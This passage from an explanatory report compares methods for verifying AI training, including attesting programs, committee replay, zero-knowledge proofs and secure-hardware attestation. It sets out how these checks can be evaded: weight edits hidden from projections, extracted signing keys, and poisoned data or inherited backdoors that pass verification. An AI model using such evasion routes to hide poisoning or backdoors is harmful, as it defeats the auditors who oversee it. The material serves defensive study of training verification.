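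For a row of three weights, the program might record only w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃. Changing any one weight changes this number, so a cheat has to alter at least two weights to hide a change, for example by raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 1. In general, if the program records l numbers for a row, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

When the program checks a step, it compares the projections, the full optimizer state, and one weight chosen at random. The more weights a cheat has to alter, the more likely the random check is to find one of them.

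#### What the soundness bound guarantees

The paper proves that k false steps escape with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is the larger of

1 − p and 1 − p × c ÷ N.

Here p is the chance of checking a step, N is the number of weights in the model, and c is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter.

The first expression gives 99% per step at p = 0.01. It applies to cheating that changes the optimizer state, as training on undeclared data normally does. The program compares the full state, so it catches this cheating whenever it checks the affected step.

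The second expression covers someone who edits the weights directly in a way that the projection cannot detect, and here the guarantee is extremely weak. Suppose a model has 2 billion weights in rows of 2,000, and the program records 20 numbers per row. A hidden change then has to alter only 21 weights, and

ε = 1 − 0.01 × 21 ÷ 2,000,000,000 ≈ 0.9999999999.

Three hundred such edits could all escape detection with a probability of more than 99.9999%. If every edit altered weights in every row, that bound would fall only to about 97%.

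These are upper limits, and cheating may be harder in practice. The researchers tried to alter a model with 100 million weights so that it behaved differently on chosen text while its projection stayed the same. Every attempt they report left a detectable difference in the projection. The result is encouraging, but it covers one kind of attack on one small model, and the theorem doesn't rule out a better attack.

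#### Asking whether a text was used

The program also hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in the training data. If the tokens are x₁ to x_L, the hash is

x₁a^(L−1) + x₂a^(L−2) + … + x_L, modulo a large prime number.

With L = 3 and a = 10, the tokens 4, 7 and 2 hash to 472. If the next token is 5, the program can compute the next hash from this one as (472 − 400) × 10 + 5 = 725. Hashing every overlapping passage this way takes little computation.

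To check whether the vendor trained on a particular letter, an assessor hashes the letter's passages and searches the record for those hashes. A match is evidence that the letter was used. If there is no match, the training recorded in that chain did not use those exact passages, except possibly in false steps that the checks missed. This is much stronger evidence of exclusion than a membership test on the finished model provides.

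An assessor who has the declared data can also check whether the declaration is complete by hashing all of the data. Any entry in the record that matches none of these hashes shows that the trainer used undeclared data, but not what that data was.

A query matches only exact wording, so it would miss a summary or a reworded letter. Queries also create a privacy risk, because someone who knew most of a patient's letter could try each possible diagnosis and see which version was in the record. The vendor should therefore restrict who can search the record.

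#### Tests and costs

When the program checked 1% of steps, the system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, provided the amount was large enough for a realistic poisoning attack. It detected additions much better than the memorisation test did. But the researchers spread their attacks evenly through the training, which makes them easier to catch than attacks concentrated in a few steps.

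The researchers measured training time and memory use for models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights. When they split the largest model across two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a ten-day run would take up to 12 days. These figures come from training on 100 million tokens rather than a complete run, and the system performs best when the chips spend much of their time exchanging data. The verifier can read the record as a stream, without storing all of it.

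#### Trust in the attesting program

All these results assume that the trainer cannot tamper with the attesting program, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer. The program is scrambled to hide its secret keys and make it hard to alter. Copy protection for films and games uses similar methods, and determined attackers have often defeated it.

The program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code. The program checks for signs that this code has modified the attesting functions, but the paper calls this protection "best-effort". Someone who extracted the keys could sign a completely false record.

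The mathematical proof assumes a safer version, in which the program produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The researchers used scrambling instead because it is faster. At present, the system is probably better suited to research leaderboards, where the reward for cheating is small, than to suppliers with a strong financial reason to cheat.

### OVIG: replay by a committee

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks training by repeating parts of it. The system is for a customer who specifies a fine-tuning job and pays an outside company to run it. The company commits to its results, and a committee then replays randomly selected intervals of the training on its own computers.

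This brings back the rounding problem. The researchers deal with it by measuring how much honest runs differ across ten types of graphics processor and setting their tolerance to match. They compare gradients rather than weights, because later operations can shrink a suspicious difference before it reaches the weights. They also look at the whole range of differences instead of a single total, since a large change to a few numbers can go unnoticed in a total over millions.

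With fixed training settings, the system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. When the researchers reused a tolerance with different data, settings or hardware, the highest rate of wrongful rejection was 1.1%.

The system caught every attack in the tests, including skipped data, lower-precision calculations and a manipulation designed to stay within the tolerance. Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data each missed that last attack in at least one setting.

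Checking a Qwen3 language model's training added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the initial measurements. Keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps reduced storage almost 2,000-fold. Su and colleagues report that making every chip produce identical results instead needed 4.75 times as much extra computation.

OVIG guarantees less than *Training Witnesses*. It is designed to detect only deviations that visibly change the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimizer state. It also requires an honest majority on the committee. The committee members see the data they replay, which would be hard to justify for patient letters.

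It also relies on a deposit, which the company loses if the committee finds cheating. If cheating would gain the company $1,000 and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the deposit has to be more than $9,000 to make cheating unprofitable. This should deter a company that wants to save on computing, but it is much weaker against someone who values a working backdoor more than the deposit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

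A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The vendor could use one to prove that it fine-tuned the model on a committed dataset, while keeping both the dataset and the weights secret.

#### How a proof works

The prover first rewrites the training calculation as equations between whole numbers. A language model's computation is mostly multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the prover replies with a short formula, and the number of terms left to check is halved.

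For operations that are hard to write as equations, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers from a range of about 2²⁵⁴ values. In a check with 30 rounds and formulas of degree 2, the chance that a false sum passes is at most about 60 ÷ 2²⁵⁴, or 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵. The prover has to prove every step, so a single false step is almost certain to be caught, whereas replaying 1% of the steps would miss it 99% of the time.

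#### What it costs

*zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *Training Witnesses* reports that zkDL takes less than a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights. Another system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step on a small image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

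The largest published proofs of training updates cover fine-tuning with LoRA. Liao and colleagues proved single steps for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. Each step used one example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to prepare the commitments. Verification took less than four seconds.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One reason is that the proof has to cover every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, those values take up about 2.9 terabytes over a single step. They fit on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time. When the researchers ran the system on a longer input with a 13-billion-weight model, a step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

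The hospital's vendor trained on 60,000 examples, counting each pass separately, and the training took an hour. At these speeds, generating the proofs on one chip would take between 85 and 173 days, not including the commitments. The vendor could divide that work among many chips, but checking 60,000 separate proofs would still take the verifier between 31 and 62 hours, much longer than repeating the training.

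Combining the proofs into one would solve that problem, and researchers have done this for smaller models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports combined proofs that take 17 to 31 seconds per step to produce and less than 200 milliseconds to check. The paper does not state the model's size, so its figures are hard to compare with the others.

For a small job, the main reason to use a zero-knowledge proof is therefore confidentiality, but that confidentiality is incomplete. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training method, because the verifier needs to know which calculation the prover is proving. Developers often consider the method a trade secret.

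Proving how a leading model was pretrained, from start to finish, is much further away. Pierre Peigné and colleagues argued in 2026 that such a proof is possible, but *Training Witnesses* describes their work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

#### Proving less than the whole training

A developer can save time by proving a narrower claim. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions.

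The time a proof takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. Using a 512-token input, Liang and colleagues measured 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof.

The hospital could use this method to confirm a safety score for a secret model, but not to find out whether the vendor trained it on other hospitals' letters. The method proves nothing about how the developer trained the model, even though the paper's title includes the words "Proof of Training".

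ZkAudit is closer to what the hospital needs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to a dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for other calculations on the hidden data, such as how many examples contain another hospital's name, and get a proven answer without seeing any of the examples.

### Attestation by secure hardware

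Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to stop the computer's owner from reading or changing it. The chip hashes the program and signs a statement that this exact program ran, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the statement can link a training script and a list of data files to the finished weights.

This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and it keeps the data private. The program can also run ordinary training software. But the statement covers only what the measured program does. If the script can download files during training, the auditor needs to check that the script hashes those too.

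The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's protections, and researchers have broken such protections several times. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted the key that Intel's SGX technology used to sign its statements. In 2025, another group extracted such keys from newer servers with an inexpensive device attached to the memory. Anyone with a stolen key can sign false statements. Physical attacks are a particular concern here because a dishonest vendor may own the computer. Renting protected machines from a cloud company would make these attacks harder, since the vendor could not open the server.

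Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI software on protected hardware still faces risks from the processor's internal design and from the computer around it. They call hardware attestation an important but incomplete basis for trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, developers could soon build verification tools on existing commercial chips, but tools able to withstand a determined opponent, such as a government breaking a treaty, still need research.

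### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can support | Whom or what one must trust | Added cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay on matching hardware | Completeness and procedure for the recorded run | The auditor, who sees everything | About the same as the training | Depends on the auditor's budget |
| Proof-of-Learning | Little, since researchers have forged its logs | The verifier's choice of tolerance | Stored checkpoints and some replay | Small image classifiers |
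| Proof-of-Training-Data | That most of the declared data was used; large additions | The verifier, who sees the data and weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus replay | Training of a 124-million-weight model |
| *Training Witnesses* | Inclusion, exclusion and completeness for recorded steps | The attesting program | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion weights |
| OVIG | That the company followed the declared procedure, if deviations show in the gradients | Most of the committee, and the initial measurements | 14.3% more computation | A Qwen3 language model |
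| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | That every update used the committed data and procedure | Standard cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | About 1,000 times the training step | Single steps with 13 billion weights |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score on an auditor's questions | Standard cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | 131 seconds for the main operations at 13 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
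| Secure hardware | That a measured program ran on hashed files | The manufacturer and the chip's protections | Usually small | Commercial chips already offer it |

The methods can support one another. A vendor could run the attesting program from *Training Witnesses* on secure hardware, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat both the program and the hardware. An auditor could also replay a few intervals of the training on a separate computer to check that the attesting program's output was accurate.

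### What all these methods leave out

None of these methods determines whether the declared data is harmful, so someone still has to examine it. If a contractor put 250 poisoned examples into a dataset and the vendor trained on it as declared, the replay would match, the record would be valid and the zero-knowledge proof would succeed.

For reinforcement learning, the assessor also has to examine the reward. A record of the answers a model learned from might not show that the scoring program was sensible, or even that it scored those answers as declared.

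A record also cannot show what happened before it began. The hospital's vendor could record its fine-tuning perfectly and still inherit a backdoor from the base model. *Training Witnesses* assumes that the verifier has the starting weights and would notice undeclared information in them, but inspecting weights is not a reliable way to find a backdoor. The base model's publisher would need to have recorded the pretraining as well, and the last weights in that record would have to match the first in the vendor's.

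The vendor could also keep training the model after the record ends, so an inspector would have to compare the file on the server with the record's last entry.

Most existing models have no such record, and nobody can create a trustworthy one afterwards. If a developer kept its checkpoints and data, an auditor can still replay some intervals or look for the memorisation pattern, as Choi and colleagues did with the published Pythia checkpoints. That would be useful evidence, but the developer could have altered the files since training, and there is no earlier commitment to check them against. If the developer kept only the final weights, it would have to train a new model to get a checkable history.
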